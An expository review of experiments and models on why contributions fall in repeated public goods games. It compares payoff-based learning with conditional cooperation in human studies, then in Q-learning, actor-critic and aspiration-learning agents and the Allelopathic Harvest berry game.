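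Players in a black box don't know that other players exist, so disappointment with others can't explain a decline in their contributions. Their contributions still decline, at least in small groups with a low return. In *The Black Box as a Control for Payoff-Based Learning in Economic Games*, Burton-Chellew and West (2022) report that average contributions in their first such experiment started at 40% to 50% and fell to about 15% by round 16, much as they did in the ordinary game. This shows that payoff-based learning alone can produce the decline seen in the ordinary game, but not that people in that game learn this way, because unlike black box players, they have read the rules.

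A more specific test uses the speed of the decline. In the Zurich game, a player who gives all 20 tokens instead of none loses 12, while the other three can raise that player's earnings by up to 24. A player can easily give more and still earn more than in the previous round, because the others also gave more. Burton-Chellew and West measure this with what they call influence, the share of the possible range in a player's earnings that the player controls:

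influence = (1 − *m*) ÷ [(1 − *m*) + *m* × (*N* − 1)]

Here *m* is the marginal per capita return, assumed to be below 1, and *N* is the group size. The Zurich game has an influence of 12 ÷ 36, or one third. A higher return or a larger group lowers the influence, so a payoff-based learner should learn more slowly.

The Oxford experiment compared three black boxes. In the 2022 paper, Burton-Chellew and West repeated them but replaced the hidden people with hidden programs that put in a random number of coins from 0 to 20.

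| Group size | Marginal per capita return | Influence | Final input, hidden people, 16 rounds | Final input, hidden programs, 16 rounds | Final input, hidden programs, 40 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.43 | 3.0 coins | 4.7 coins | not run |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.11 | 10.1 coins | 9.4 coins | 6.2 coins |
| 12 | 0.4 | 0.12 | 10.3 coins | 9.7 coins | 5.4 coins |

With high influence, people learned within 16 rounds to contribute little. With low influence, they appeared to have learned nothing after 16 rounds, but those who played 40 rounds contributed much less by the end. The programs they played with never learned or cut back, so people's contributions can fall even when their partners' contributions don't.

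The 2021 paper also tested the idea on 237 ordinary public goods games from 129 studies, with 17,940 participants. Contributions started at 49% on average and fell by 2.4 points per round, and they fell faster in games with higher influence. The results of Isaac, Walker and Thomas in the previous section fit this pattern. In their groups of four, contributions dropped steeply at the lower return, where influence is 0.44, and hardly changed at the higher return, where influence is 0.10.

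Conditional cooperation alone doesn't obviously explain this pattern, since a player who matches others should respond to their contributions whatever the return. But a generous person might well give more, and be more patient with free riders, when each token costs less and helps more. Burton-Chellew and West tried several models of this kind, and none predicted the rates of decline as well as influence did. They assumed, however, the same proportions of conditional cooperators and free riders at every return. If a higher return turned some free riders into cooperators, contributions would decline more slowly even if no one learned from their earnings.

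Results from games with a return above 1 are harder for the other side to explain. Contributing everything is then best for both the player and the group, so selfish and generous players should both do it. In ten such games with 255 participants, people began by contributing about 66%, and contributions rose faster where influence was higher. Generosity could not explain the low start. Burton-Chellew and West accept that spite is another possible explanation, because a player who gives less ends up ahead of the others.

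### Training players before they start

If confusion causes the early contributions, better instruction should reduce them. In *Confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior in public goods games*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) trained participants more thoroughly and then compared how they played with people and with computers. Participants contributed significantly more when playing with people, and the mix of player types also differed between the two conditions. The researchers concluded that social preferences are crucial when the partners are human, and suggested that participants who still gave to computers may have been following a social norm.

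The two sides disagree about how well this training worked. Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments*, point out that 4% of participants in the second experiment failed the new comprehension question, but 74% failed an older one much like that used in Lausanne. The new question stated how much the others had given and asked which contribution would earn the player most. The older one asked whether the best contribution depends on what the others give. A person can answer the new question correctly by working out one case and still not see that contributing nothing earns the most whatever the others give. Strømland and colleagues add that some people may think their choice influences what others do in the same round.

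In *Insufficient evidence to conclude that confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior*, Fosgaard and Wengström (2024) object that Wang and colleagues had no comparison group with ordinary instructions, so nobody can tell what the training changed. They note that the trained participants still gave substantial amounts to computers. They also report that Ferraro and Vossler found people give less to computers when the instructions call a contribution a donation than when they call it an investment. The Lausanne instructions used the word "investment", which may have encouraged people to expect a return.

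Wang and colleagues responded in *Reply to Strømland et al.* that experimenters should minimise confusion rather than use it to explain cooperation. This is sensible advice for designing experiments, but it does not establish how confused earlier participants were.

The most direct test of instruction counts against the confused-learners hypothesis. Granulo, Kerschreiter and Kocher (2023), in *Cooperation and confusion in public goods games*, told some participants which strategies maximise individual income and which maximise group income, and did not tell the others. People who contribute only by mistake should give less once they know this, but the information had no significant effect on planned contributions, actual contributions or beliefs about others. Either the participants already understood the incentives, or they did not learn from a written explanation what they would have learned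 from experience.

### Restarts, rebounds and changing plans

Andreoni's restart effect is still the hardest finding for simple payoff-based learning to explain. Burton-Chellew (2022), in *The restart effect in social dilemmas shows humans are self-interested not altruistic*, reports that the effect also appears when people play with computer players programmed to replicate human decisions. He attributes it to a mixture of self-interest and mistaken beliefs about the payoffs. This explanation is compatible with confusion, but it implies that people respond to more than their own past earnings, because a player who thinks it pays to match others has to form some expectation about what the others will do.

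Contributions can even recover without an announcement. In *Expressed disapproval does not sustain long-term cooperation as effectively as costly punishment* (Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay, 2024), 12 groups of four played an ordinary game for 40 rounds as a comparison for the other conditions. Contributions fell at first, returned to their initial level around round 20, and then slowly fell again. Players saw everyone's contributions and earnings after each round, so they could have learned that giving less earns more. Some individuals repeatedly switched between giving everything and giving nothing. Sparks and colleagues did not expect the rebound and suggest that some players may have been bored.

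The tables of planned contributions seem to favour conditional cooperation, because Zurich participants filled them in much the same way before and after ten rounds. But each person filled in the table only once, and similar averages can hide individuals changing in opposite directions. Andreozzi, Ploner and Saral (2020), in *The stability of conditional cooperation*, asked 134 people in Trento for a new plan in each of ten rounds. In their two-player game, one player moved first and the other replied. Each could transfer 0, 50 or 100 tokens, and the recipient got triple the amount. Everyone stated in advance how they would reply to each possible transfer, and partners changed every round.

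In the first round, 67% of participants planned to reply to larger transfers with larger ones, and 22% planned to transfer nothing no matter what the first player did. Andreozzi and colleagues counted a person as stable if their first plan was also their most common one in the last five rounds. Of those who first planned to transfer nothing, 77% were stable, compared with 30% of those who first planned to match the first player exactly. Over the ten rounds, the number who planned to match exactly fell, and the number who planned to transfer nothing rose by a similar amount.

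Changing beliefs about others can't easily explain this, since the plan already specifies a reply to every transfer. A conditional cooperator who expects less from others should still promise a large reply to a large transfer. Andreozzi and colleagues found that beliefs did affect the plans, but the drift towards replying with nothing remained after they accounted for beliefs.

The researchers consider three explanations for the decline. Selfish people may learn from experience that reciprocating costs money. Reciprocators may discover that others would not reciprocate, and stop offering to do so themselves. Or people may cooperate early because they could meet the same partners again. To test the second explanation, the researchers showed half the participants their partner's full plan whenever those participants had moved first. If that explanation were right, seeing the plans should have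 sped up the decline, but it did not. This makes the first explanation more likely, but it does not rule out the third. Nor does it show that the people who changed had been confused. They had passed a test on the rules and played four practice rounds, and some may have known the cost of reciprocating from the start and become less willing to pay it.

### Mixed motives and hidden intentions

Neither of the two accounts has to hold for every person. Ackermann and Murphy (2019), in *Explaining Cooperative Behavior in Public Goods Games*, measured people's concern for others separately from their beliefs about what others would contribute. Together, these measures explained more than half of the variation in contributions, which leaves a good deal to be explained by learning, error and other causes. Janssen and Ahn (2006), in *Learning, signaling, and social preferences in public-good games*,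 fitted a range of learning models and theories of social preferences to experimental data. Their estimates suggested that players form beliefs about others and take into account that the others are learning too. But they concluded that researchers still lacked a powerful method for choosing between such models.

Hausladen, Engel and Schubert (2026), in *Identifying Latent Intentions via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, started from the data instead of a list of motives. They collected 50,390 decisions by 2,938 people in games of 7, 10, 20 and 30 rounds. They grouped players whose contributions followed a similar course, even if the changes came in different rounds. Then they applied inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the rewards that would make the players' behaviour sensible. Their version assumes that in each round a player has one of two hidden intentions, roughly to cooperate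 or to defect, and may switch between rounds.

The ten-round games produced six groups of players:

| Group | Contributions over the game |
|---|---|
| Persistent free riders | Close to zero throughout |
| Switchers | Back and forth between high and low |
| Threshold switchers | Almost everything at first, then a sudden and lasting drop |
| Gradual decliners | High at first, falling unevenly, with most defection near the end |
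| Unconditional cooperators | High even when the others give little |
| Consistent cooperators | High, in groups where the others also give a lot |

The grouping is by similarity, so a persistent free rider here may have occasionally contributed a little. Hausladen and colleagues also sorted everyone by first-round contribution alone. They called the 14.0% who gave at most a tenth of their tokens free riders, the 27.6% who gave at least nine tenths full contributors, and the remaining 58.4% conditional cooperators. The label "conditional cooperator" is a guess, because one can't tell from a single contribution whether someone responds to others.

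The main new finding is the Switchers, who make up 21.4% of all players. Earlier studies mostly put such people in a leftover category. Switchers' contributions followed other players' only weakly, with a correlation of 0.14 compared with 0.41 for everyone else. They were less common in longer games. Their share was 41% when a game lasted 7 rounds and 34% when it lasted 10, but only 10% when it lasted 20, and the 30-round games had none. Hausladen and colleagues suggest that people experiment early on and settle down if they have time. But different people played the short and long games, and some of the 20-round games included extra features such as punishment, so length may not be the reason.

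The threshold switchers matter more for the dispute about decline. Each dropped to free riding suddenly, but they did so in different rounds, so the average over many such players falls smoothly. A gradual decline in the average is therefore not evidence that individuals learn gradually. The sudden drops fit a conditional cooperator who will no longer tolerate the others' behavior, but they also fit a selfish player who tries giving nothing and finds that this earns more. The data can't distinguish these explanations, because everyone saw the others' average contribution and the model did not treat players' own earnings as a separate influence. The grouping is also loose, since it accounts for only 29.5% of the variation in players' contributions over time, and 27% of players resemble another group more than their own.

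### Predictions that separate the accounts

An average that falls over time fits both accounts, so a useful test has to change something that matters to only one kind of player. These are the predictions for a pure payoff-based learner and for a conditional cooperator who understands the game:

| Change to the game | Payoff-based learner | Conditional cooperator |
|---|---|---|
| Partners always give the same high amount | Contributions fall | Contributions settle at the player's preferred response to that amount |
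| Partners start giving much more halfway through | No lasting recovery | Contributions rise |
| Players see others' contributions but not their own earnings | The decline slows or stops | The decline continues |
| The group is larger, with the same return per token | The decline slows | No direct effect |
| The return per token rises above 1 | Contributions start at a middling level and rise | Contributions are high from the start |
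| The game restarts with the same payoffs | Contributions stay low | Contributions rise if the player expects others to start afresh |

The first test is difficult to run with people. If they know that their partners are programs, they may treat them differently from human partners, and if they don't know, the experimenter has deceived them. Researchers can run the test on artificial agents without this problem. They also know an agent's reward, which they can only guess at in a person, and they decide whether the agent sees the others' contributions. An agent that receives no information about others, even indirectly through its rewards, cannot be a conditional cooperator.

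Even with a known reward, matching others' contributions does not prove that an agent cares about fairness. A selfish agent that sees what its partners contribute may learn to match them if they respond by giving more later. To rule this out, the partners in the first two tests must follow a schedule set in advance.

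## Simple reinforcement learners in the token game

The simplest learning agent that can play the token game keeps a numerical estimate of what each possible contribution earns. It usually makes the contribution with the highest estimate, occasionally tries another at random, and corrects the estimate after each round. This makes it a payoff-based learner. If its partners behave steadily, it ends up free riding. However, several studies report simple agents that keep contributing, in some cases because their estimates are wrong and in others because contributing earns them more in the long run.

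### The update by hand

Most of these studies use Q-learning. After taking action *a* and receiving reward *r*, the agent changes its estimate Q(*a*):

Q(*a*) ← Q(*a*) + α × [*r* + γ × highest estimate − Q(*a*)]

The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the estimate moves towards the new evidence. The discount factor γ sets how much future rewards count, and the agent uses its highest estimate to approximate what it can earn from the next round on. An agent that observes something about its situation keeps separate estimates for each situation, or state.

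Suppose an agent in the Zurich game can give either 0 or 20 tokens, and the other three players together give 30 in every round. The agent earns 20 if it contributes and 32 if it doesn't. Let α be 0.2 and γ be 0, and let both estimates start at 25.

| Round | Contribution | Earnings | Estimate for giving 20 | Estimate for giving 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 24.0 | 25.0 |
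| 2 | 0 | 32 | 24.0 | 26.4 |
| 3 | 20, as a random trial | 20 | 23.2 | 26.4 |

In round 1 the estimate for contributing falls from 25 to 24, a fifth of the way to 20. From then on, the agent contributes only when it experiments. With enough trials, the estimates approach 20 for contributing and 32 for not contributing. The difference is the 12 tokens an agent always loses by contributing 20.

Giving weight to future rewards makes no difference here. With γ at 0.9, the estimate for free riding approaches 32 ÷ 0.1, or 320, and the estimate for contributing approaches 20 + 0.9 × 320, or 308. Both estimates include the same future reward because the agent's current action does not affect the next round. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows that future rewards cancel out in this way in one-shot games generally.

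The decline can be slow, though. Many of these agents follow an ε-greedy rule, choosing at random with a small probability ε and otherwise taking the action with the highest estimate. If ε is 1% and there are two actions, the agent takes the less favoured one about once in 200 rounds. It would learn almost nothing about that action in the ten rounds of a typical human experiment.

### Learners that mislead each other

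The example assumes that the other players don't change. If all four are learning, they can make the same errors at the same time. Suppose all four contribute 20 tokens and estimate that this earns about 32. One of them tries free riding, earns 44 and switches. The others do the same, and soon everyone free rides and earns 20. Each agent now updates its estimate for free riding every round, so that estimate falls quickly. The estimate for contributing stays near 32 for a while, because the agents rarely test it. Once free riding looks worse, they go back to contributing, and if they do so at about the same time, they earn 32 again.

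Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, analysed this process in a two-player prisoner's dilemma and called it spontaneous coupling. Their Q-learners had no memory of earlier rounds and explored independently, but could still cooperate most of the time, in irregular cycles. Neither agent rewarded or punished the other. Each compared the value of mutual cooperation with that of mutual defection, which is the wrong comparison for an agent that controls only its own move. The cycles disappear if agents update their estimates for all actions at the same speed. An agent in the token game could do this by working out that giving nothing would have earned it 12 tokens more, whatever the others did.

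Geng and colleagues calculated how much agents can explore and still sustain this kind of cooperation. In their two-player game, cooperating costs the giver *c* and brings the partner *b*, and the agents start with identical estimates. Cooperation can persist if the exploration rate ε is below 1 − √(*c* ÷ *b*) and the starting estimates are optimistic enough. In a two-player token game with a multiplier of 1.6, giving 20 tokens costs 4 and brings the partner 16, so the limit is 0.5. The less the agents explore, the closer they come to cooperating all the time. Geng and colleagues don't count this as a solution to the dilemma, because defecting still pays more in every round and the agents just haven't learned that it does.

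The same caution applies to the high contributions reported in *Evolutionary Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Group Social Dilemmas* (Mintz and Fu, 2024). In this study, Q-learners without memory played in groups of five, and each contributed either 1 or nothing. Each contribution returned 0.9 to every member, so a contributor lost only 0.1. The agents chose by a softmax rule, which makes actions with higher estimated values more likely and has a temperature setting that controls how random the choice is. After 500 rounds, agents with a high learning rate and a low discount factor contributed 85% of the time.

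When Mintz and Fu raised the return to 1.1, which makes contributing profitable, contributions reached a similar level, so profitability had little effect on how much the agents contributed. Mintz and Fu point out that the other members determine most of an agent's payoff. By the measure of influence that Burton-Chellew and West used for people, a player controls one third of the range of its earnings in the Zurich game but less than 3% here. Low influence explains why the agents were slow to learn to free ride, but not why they contributed much more than half the time. Spontaneous coupling may be the reason, though Mintz and Fu did not test for it. In other simulations they also replaced some agents with the offspring of high earners, which adds evolution to learning, but they did not do this for the 85% result.

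### Agents that see how many contributed

An agent has a better reason to contribute if its partners respond to what it does. Barbosa, Costa and colleagues, in *Emergence of Cooperation in N-Person Dilemmas through Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning*, gave agents different amounts of information about the previous round. Groups of five played with a marginal per capita return of 0.4, and each agent contributed one token or none. The simplest type remembered nothing, and the researchers expected it to always free ride. Another type remembered its own last move and what most of the others had done. The best-informed type remembered its own last move and exactly how many players had contributed.

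After 20,000 rounds of learning, the researchers took one agent from each of five separately trained groups and had these five play together with learning turned off. Agents that knew only the majority's move and used an ε-greedy rule with ε at 0.001 contributed 35% of the time. The best-informed agents contributed more than 80% of the time when they used an actor-critic method. In this method, one part of the program (the critic) estimates how good each action is, and another part (the actor) stores a probability of contributing in each state and adjusts it in small steps.

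These are the average probabilities that the best-informed agents learned:

| Contributors in the last round | Chance of contributing after having contributed | Chance of contributing after having given nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 58% |
| 1 | 18% | 6% |
| 2 | 24% | 2% |
| 3 | 61% | 2% |
| 4 | almost 100% | 2% |
| 5 | 60% | – |

The group settles into having four contributors and one free rider. Each contributor gets back 1.6 for its token, a gain of 0.6, while the free rider gains the full 1.6. A contributor that dropped out would gain 1.2 in that round. But the remaining three would then each contribute with only 61% probability, and the group would soon earn nothing. After a round without contributions, each agent contributes with 58% probability, until four of them contribute together. If all five follow the average probabilities, that happens in about a quarter of such attempts.

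These agents resemble conditional cooperators over part of the range, but they learned only from their own rewards. An agent does better by contributing because the others would stop if it stopped. This also benefits the free rider, since the others keep contributing.

Cooperation was lower in larger groups and rose sharply with the multiplier. It was also higher with a lower learning rate, a higher discount factor and less exploration. Among agents that knew the majority's move, it ranged from almost 80% with very little exploration to less than 10% with more. Some of the cooperation at low exploration may have persisted because agents rarely tried alternatives. They changed strategy about 105 times on average during learning when the exploration rate ε was 0.01, but fewer than two times when it was 0.0001. Lack of exploration is a less likely explanation for the best-informed actor-critic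 agents, which changed strategy about 25 times and still cooperated.

Mintz and Fu found the opposite effects of learning rate and discounting, probably because their agents had no memory. A high discount factor only inflates the estimates of an agent without states, which can make the effect of an early chance result persist. If an agent can observe how the others respond, a high discount factor makes it give more weight to how those responses will reduce its later payoffs.

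### When today's contribution changes tomorrow

Geng and colleagues worked out how much an agent must value the future for cooperation to last. In one strategy they studied, win-stay, lose-shift, a player contributes if both players made the same choice in the previous round and otherwise gives nothing. After a defection, both players give nothing for one round and then contribute again. This strategy is stable if the discount factor γ exceeds *c* ÷ (*b* − *c*), or one third in the two-player token game. *Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation*, which also studies two players, finds that the strategy needs a low exploration rate as well as a high discount factor.

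The environment can take the place of a partner's memory. In another of Geng and colleagues' games, the group is either in a prosperous state, with a multiplier of 2.8, or in a degraded one, with a multiplier of 1.2. The chance that the state degrades equals the share of players who give nothing, and it recovers only if everyone contributes. Each agent sees only which state the group is in.

Take a prosperous group of four in which everyone contributes 1 in both states. A player who stops saves 1 and loses 2.8 ÷ 4 from the pool, for a gain of 0.3. But stopping also creates a one-in-four chance of degradation, which would cost the player 1.6 in the next round before the others' contributions restored prosperity. The expected loss is 0.4 × γ, so contributing pays if γ is above 0.75. In a group of five, a player gains 0.44 by stopping and risks an expected loss of at most 0.32, so no amount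 of patience is enough. The general condition is

group size < *r*A + γ × (*r*A − *r*B)

where *r*A and *r*B are the multipliers in the two states, and γ × (*r*A − *r*B) is at least 1. In simulations with γ at 0.999, agents that started out free riding learned to contribute in groups of three, and did so less often in larger groups. Geng and colleagues placed these groups on a network, but the condition depends only on group size. The number of groups each agent belonged to affected how quickly cooperation appeared.

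### More information, lattices and imitation

When Barbosa and colleagues used ε-greedy agents, those that knew the exact number of contributors cooperated less than those that knew only the majority's move. An agent that knows the exact number has more states to learn about and visits each one less often, so its estimates may be poorer.

Ku, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of cooperation with Q-learning*, also found that a moderate amount of information worked best. Their agents played a two-player prisoner's dilemma with each of 1 to 12 neighbours on a lattice, a grid on which agents interact only with those nearby. Each agent knew how many neighbours had cooperated. Cooperation peaked at three neighbours on the lattice and at four on a network with a few highly connected agents, though even then it was modest. With 12 neighbours, agents kept switching between cooperating and defecting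 without settling on a policy. But each added neighbour also adds a game and a partner whose behaviour the agent has to influence, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of information. Barbosa and colleagues' comparison isolates this effect better because the group size stayed the same.

In many other models of cooperation on lattices, players copy neighbours who earn more. Within a token-game group, a free rider always earns more than a contributor, so imitation within the group spreads free riding. On a lattice, contributors can survive in clusters where they mostly meet each other. A Q-learner never sees what its neighbours earn and can't copy them. Zheng, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm*, describe a comparison on a lattice in which Q-learners cooperated at a substantially lower return than imitators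 needed. *Evolution of cooperation in the public goods game with Q-learning* (2024) reports that this cooperation also required a low learning rate and a high discount factor. Because agents on a lattice belong to overlapping groups, these results don't show what would happen in one isolated group of four.

### Learning from a target

Aspiration-based learning is an older and simpler method. The agent has a target for its earnings, repeats actions that meet the target and moves away from those that don't. *Reinforcement Learning Explains Conditional Cooperation and Its Moody Cousin* (Ezaki, Horita and colleagues, 2016) used a version called the Bush-Mosteller model. In this model, the agent keeps a single intended contribution and adjusts it up or down after each round, without estimating the value of each action or planning ahead.

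In their token game, groups of four played 25 rounds with the Zurich payoffs. An agent's actual contribution varied randomly around the intended one. The model treated contributions above a threshold as cooperative and those below it as uncooperative. A satisfactory cooperative move raises the intended contribution, and a disappointing one lowers it. After an uncooperative move, the directions are reversed. The size of the change depends on how far earnings were from the target:

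*s* = tanh[β × (earnings − target)]

Here β is the agent's sensitivity, and earnings and the target are multiples of the endowment. If an agent intends to give a share *p* of the endowment, a satisfactory cooperative move changes *p* to *p* + (1 − *p*) × *s*. A disappointing cooperative move, for which *s* is negative, changes it to *p* + *p* × *s*, and a satisfactory uncooperative move changes it to *p* − *p* × *s*.

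The next table gives four worked examples, with a target of 18 tokens, a threshold of 8 tokens and β = 0.4. In each, the agent intended to give 10 tokens but gave 12 or 4 because of the random variation.

| Agent gave | Others gave on average | Earnings | New intended contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 10 | 24.8 | 11.4 |
| 12 | 2 | 15.2 | 9.4 |
| 4 | 10 | 29.6 | 7.7 |
| 4 | 2 | 20.0 | 9.6 |

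After giving 12, the agent raises its contribution if the others were generous and lowers it if they weren't. After giving 4, it lowers its contribution either way, and by more when the others were generous, because free riding then earned more. Ezaki and colleagues call this pattern moody conditional cooperation. After cooperating, players cooperate more when others cooperated too, but after defecting, they respond to others' cooperation little or slightly negatively. Earlier experiments had found this pattern in people playing the prisoner's dilemma on networks.

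The pattern depends on a low target. In the token game it appeared reliably with targets up to 20 tokens, the amount each player earns if nobody contributes. A free rider then always meets its target, while a contributor meets it only if others contribute enough. In the prisoner's dilemma, the pattern disappeared when the target was above the payoff for mutual defection, because agents who defected together were dissatisfied and started cooperating. Ezaki and colleagues used a lattice for that game, but a single group of five gave much the same result. Replacing up to half the learners with players who always defected also made little difference to how the remaining learners responded. In a follow-up, *Reinforcement learning account of network reciprocity* (2017), Ezaki and Masuda found that the model also roughly reproduced the conditions under which networks do and don't increase cooperation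 among people.

The agents in this model see only their own earnings, yet their contributions rise and fall with those of others. But the model can't explain the tables of planned contributions in the Zurich experiment. An aspiration learner has only one intended contribution, so it would enter the same number in all 21 rows, whereas more than half of the participants were conditional cooperators.

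### The test on people

Horita, Takezawa and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement learning accounts for moody conditional cooperation behavior*, tested the idea on people in groups of four, some with fixed partners and some with partners who changed every round. Contributions declined in both conditions. People who had given more than half their endowment in the last round gave more in the next, which fits the moody pattern. But those who had given little also gave more when others had been generous, unlike the agents in the table above.

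The researchers then compared how well different models predicted each person's next contribution. With fixed partners, a rule based on others' contributions and the player's own last move fitted best. With changing partners, two reinforcement learning models, including the aspiration model, fitted better. A simple conditional cooperation rule did worse in both conditions. Directional learning, in which a player keeps moving their contribution in whichever direction last paid off, did worst.

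This supports reinforcement learning in general more than it supports learning from a target. The best-fitting target was below the lowest possible payoff, so in the fitted model every payoff satisfied the players and reinforced their last choice, and higher payoffs reinforced it more. In Ezaki and colleagues' simulations of the prisoner's dilemma, however, the conditional pattern mostly disappeared when the target was that low.

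Kulkarni and Brunswicker (2024), in *Learning Nudges for Conditional Cooperation*, used aspiration learners to simulate people. They replaced one of four learners with a deep reinforcement learning agent trained to raise the other three's contributions over 25 rounds. Total contributions rose by 8% to 9%, depending on how they rewarded the agent. If that total includes the agent's own contributions, some of the increase came from the agent itself rather than from the other learners' responses to it. They checked the aspiration learners mainly by comparing how the learners responded to others' contributions with the patterns in earlier studies.

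### Whether the curves match

A model can reproduce how people respond from one round to the next without reproducing the decline in their average contributions. Few of these studies examined the decline.

| Study | Game and length | Course or level of cooperation | Comparison with people's decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mintz and Fu | Five-player public goods game, 500 rounds | Up to 85% at the end | None |
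| Barbosa and colleagues | Five-player public goods game, 20,000 rounds of learning | Below 10% to above 80% after learning | None |
| Geng and colleagues | Public goods game with two states | Rises from free riding in small groups | None |
| Ku and colleagues | Prisoner's dilemma on networks, 2 million rounds | Modest at best once stable | None |
| Ezaki and colleagues | Prisoner's dilemma on a lattice, up to 100 rounds | Falls for about 20 rounds, then stays level | Roughly similar, by their own account |

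Ezaki and colleagues' curve comes closest to the human one, but it is for the prisoner's dilemma. For the token game, they reported how agents responded to each other, not how average contributions changed over the 25 rounds. Their prisoner's dilemma agents also took the opposite of their chosen action 20% of the time, so cooperation could not have fallen below 20% even if every agent had chosen to defect. In Zurich, contributions had fallen to about 10% of the endowment by round ten. Ezaki and colleagues also set the initial probability of cooperating at 50%, so the curve's starting point is not a finding.

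## Allelopathic Harvest: agents that eat berries without replanting

In Allelopathic Harvest, a berry game built by Köster and colleagues, agents contribute by spending time replanting berries in another colour instead of eating. The agents learned to replant, but even when they all preferred the same berry, they stopped well short of the colour mix that would have fed them best. The results clearly show this shortfall. Köster and colleagues attribute it to free riding, but that cause is less clear.

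### The rules

The game is named after allelopathy, the way some plants suppress others around them. Twenty-four agents live on a grid of 50 by 30 cells with 685 berry plants in five colours, 137 of each. All the plants start out unripe. An agent earns a reward only by eating a ripe berry, which it does by walking onto it. The reward is 2 for a berry of the agent's favourite colour and 1 for any other. The plant then has to ripen again. An episode lasts 8,000 steps, and the agents start the next one with the same even mix of colours.

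Each agent also has five planting beams, one per colour, which change an unripe plant to that colour but don't work on ripe plants. Planting earns no immediate reward. The agent's figure on the map takes on the colour it last planted, so its neighbours can see what it has been planting. Another beam zaps an agent, removing it from the game for 200 steps, and the agent that fired it must wait 200 steps before zapping again. An agent sees only nine cells ahead, one behind and five to either side.

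A plant's chance of ripening rises steeply as its colour spreads through the field. The monoculture fraction, the share of plants that have the most common colour, starts each episode at 0.2.

To illustrate the effect of the steepness, suppose that a plant's chance of ripening is proportional to the cube of its colour's share. The exact rule in the game is different.

| Monoculture fraction | Plants of the main colour | Chance that one of them ripens, compared with the maximum | Supply of ripe berries in that colour, compared with the maximum |
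|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 137 | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| 0.4 | 274 | 6% | 3% |
| 0.58 | 397 | 20% | 11% |
| 0.8 | 548 | 51% | 41% |
| 1 | 685 | 100% | 100% |

The last column assumes that the agents eat berries as soon as they ripen. The supply of ripe berries grows faster than the chance of ripening because there are also more plants of that colour.

Replanting in the main colour is therefore a contribution. It speeds up every plant of that colour across the map, and any agent can eat the extra berries. An agent that only eats leaves the mix of colours unchanged. According to *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), a collection of test games for learning agents that includes a smaller version of this one, if nobody replants, the colours stay evenly mixed and berries ripen very slowly for the whole episode.

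Planting does not always contribute to the public good, though. An agent that changes a plant of the main colour to another colour slows the ripening of the berries most agents rely on. If one agent turns a red plant blue and another turns a blue plant red, both have spent time without improving the field. In the token game, by contrast, every token adds to the pool.

### Four ways to start

Köster and colleagues trained groups of agents in four settings. The field started with berries of either one colour or five, and the agents either all had the same favourite colour or were split equally among four favourites.

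| Starting colours | Tastes | Problem that remains, according to Köster and colleagues | Berries eaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | All the same | None | Maximum |
| One | Four groups | Unequal rewards | Maximum |
| Five | All the same | Free riding | Fewer |
| Five | Four groups | Free riding and disagreement about the colour | Fewest |

In the first two settings the public good is already provided, and even agents that preferred other colours learned not to replant the field. Köster and colleagues also put agents that all preferred red into an all-yellow field, and they made no serious attempt to convert it. A red field would have doubled their reward per berry, but they would have had few berries to eat during the conversion, because under the cubic rule plants in a field that is half red and half yellow ripen at an eighth of the maximum rate.

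The third setting matters most for free riding because all the agents want the same colour of berry and so have no reason to disagree about which to plant. They would all gain from more of that colour, but they stopped at a monoculture fraction of about 0.58. Köster and colleagues conclude that beyond this level an agent does better by eating and leaving further planting to others.

The group needs at least 260 replantings to get from 137 plants of one colour to 397, or about 11 per agent in 8,000 steps. Only another 12 per agent would complete the monoculture, and under the cubic rule each plant would then ripen about five times as often as it does with 397.

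The field may have ended each episode with a share somewhat higher than 0.58. Köster and colleagues define the expected monoculture fraction as an average over all the states a group passes through, and every episode in this setting starts at 0.2. For example, if the share rose steadily for the first 1,000 steps and then stayed level, an average of 0.58 would mean it levelled off at about 0.6.

### The start-up problem

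A group can also fail before free riding becomes tempting. When few others are contributing, an agent's work may be wasted, either because too few join in or because the others end up planting another colour. Köster and colleagues call this the start-up problem.

The steep cubic ripening rule makes free riding worse because the first agents to replant gain very little. In an evenly mixed field, ten replantings raise the total supply of ripe berries by only about 1%, because the colour that loses plants ripens more slowly, which nearly cancels the faster ripening of the other colour. At a monoculture fraction of 0.58, ten replantings raise the supply by about 10%.

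Different tastes make the problem harder because each group starts by planting its own favourite berry, which undoes the other groups' planting. In the fourth setting, the agents planted a lot, but they zapped each other more and ate less than agents with a shared taste.

Köster and colleagues then varied the number of agents that preferred yellow and divided the rest equally among red, green and blue. When the yellow group was small, agents contributed almost nothing to the most common colour. Above a certain group size, contributions rose quickly to the level at which free riding becomes the main problem. This is a critical mass effect, in which contributing becomes worthwhile only once enough others are working towards the same goal. All seven runs that reached high berry consumption had a large yellow group, but other runs with large yellow groups did not reach it.

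A majority wasn't always necessary. In a longer run, 11 of the 24 agents preferred red, and the other three groups had five, four and four members. Each group first learned to plant its own colour. The blue group later began planting red, then the yellow group did too, and red spread over much of the field. Both groups had learned to plant a colour they liked less because red berries were the ones that ripened.

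Köster and colleagues tested whether a few especially keen agents would solve the start-up problem by going first. They compared three groups of eight. In two of them, every agent got 3 for its favourite berry, and in the third the reward ranged from 2 to 5 with the same average. The groups with equal rewards were more successful at spreading their colour, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. However, when four equal groups competed, a change as trivial as making one colour of berry brighter was enough for that colour to win.

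The agents adjusted to each other only over the course of training, whereas human conditional cooperators change course within a few rounds. In another version, Köster and colleagues trained 12 networks and drew 24 players from them at random, with replacement, for each episode. Some episodes therefore had many more supporters of red than others, and agents could have looked around and joined the stronger side, but they didn't learn to.

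### Zapping made coordination harder

When people in public goods games punish free riders, contributions usually rise. In the berry game, however, groups settled more fully on one colour when Köster and colleagues disabled the zapping beam.

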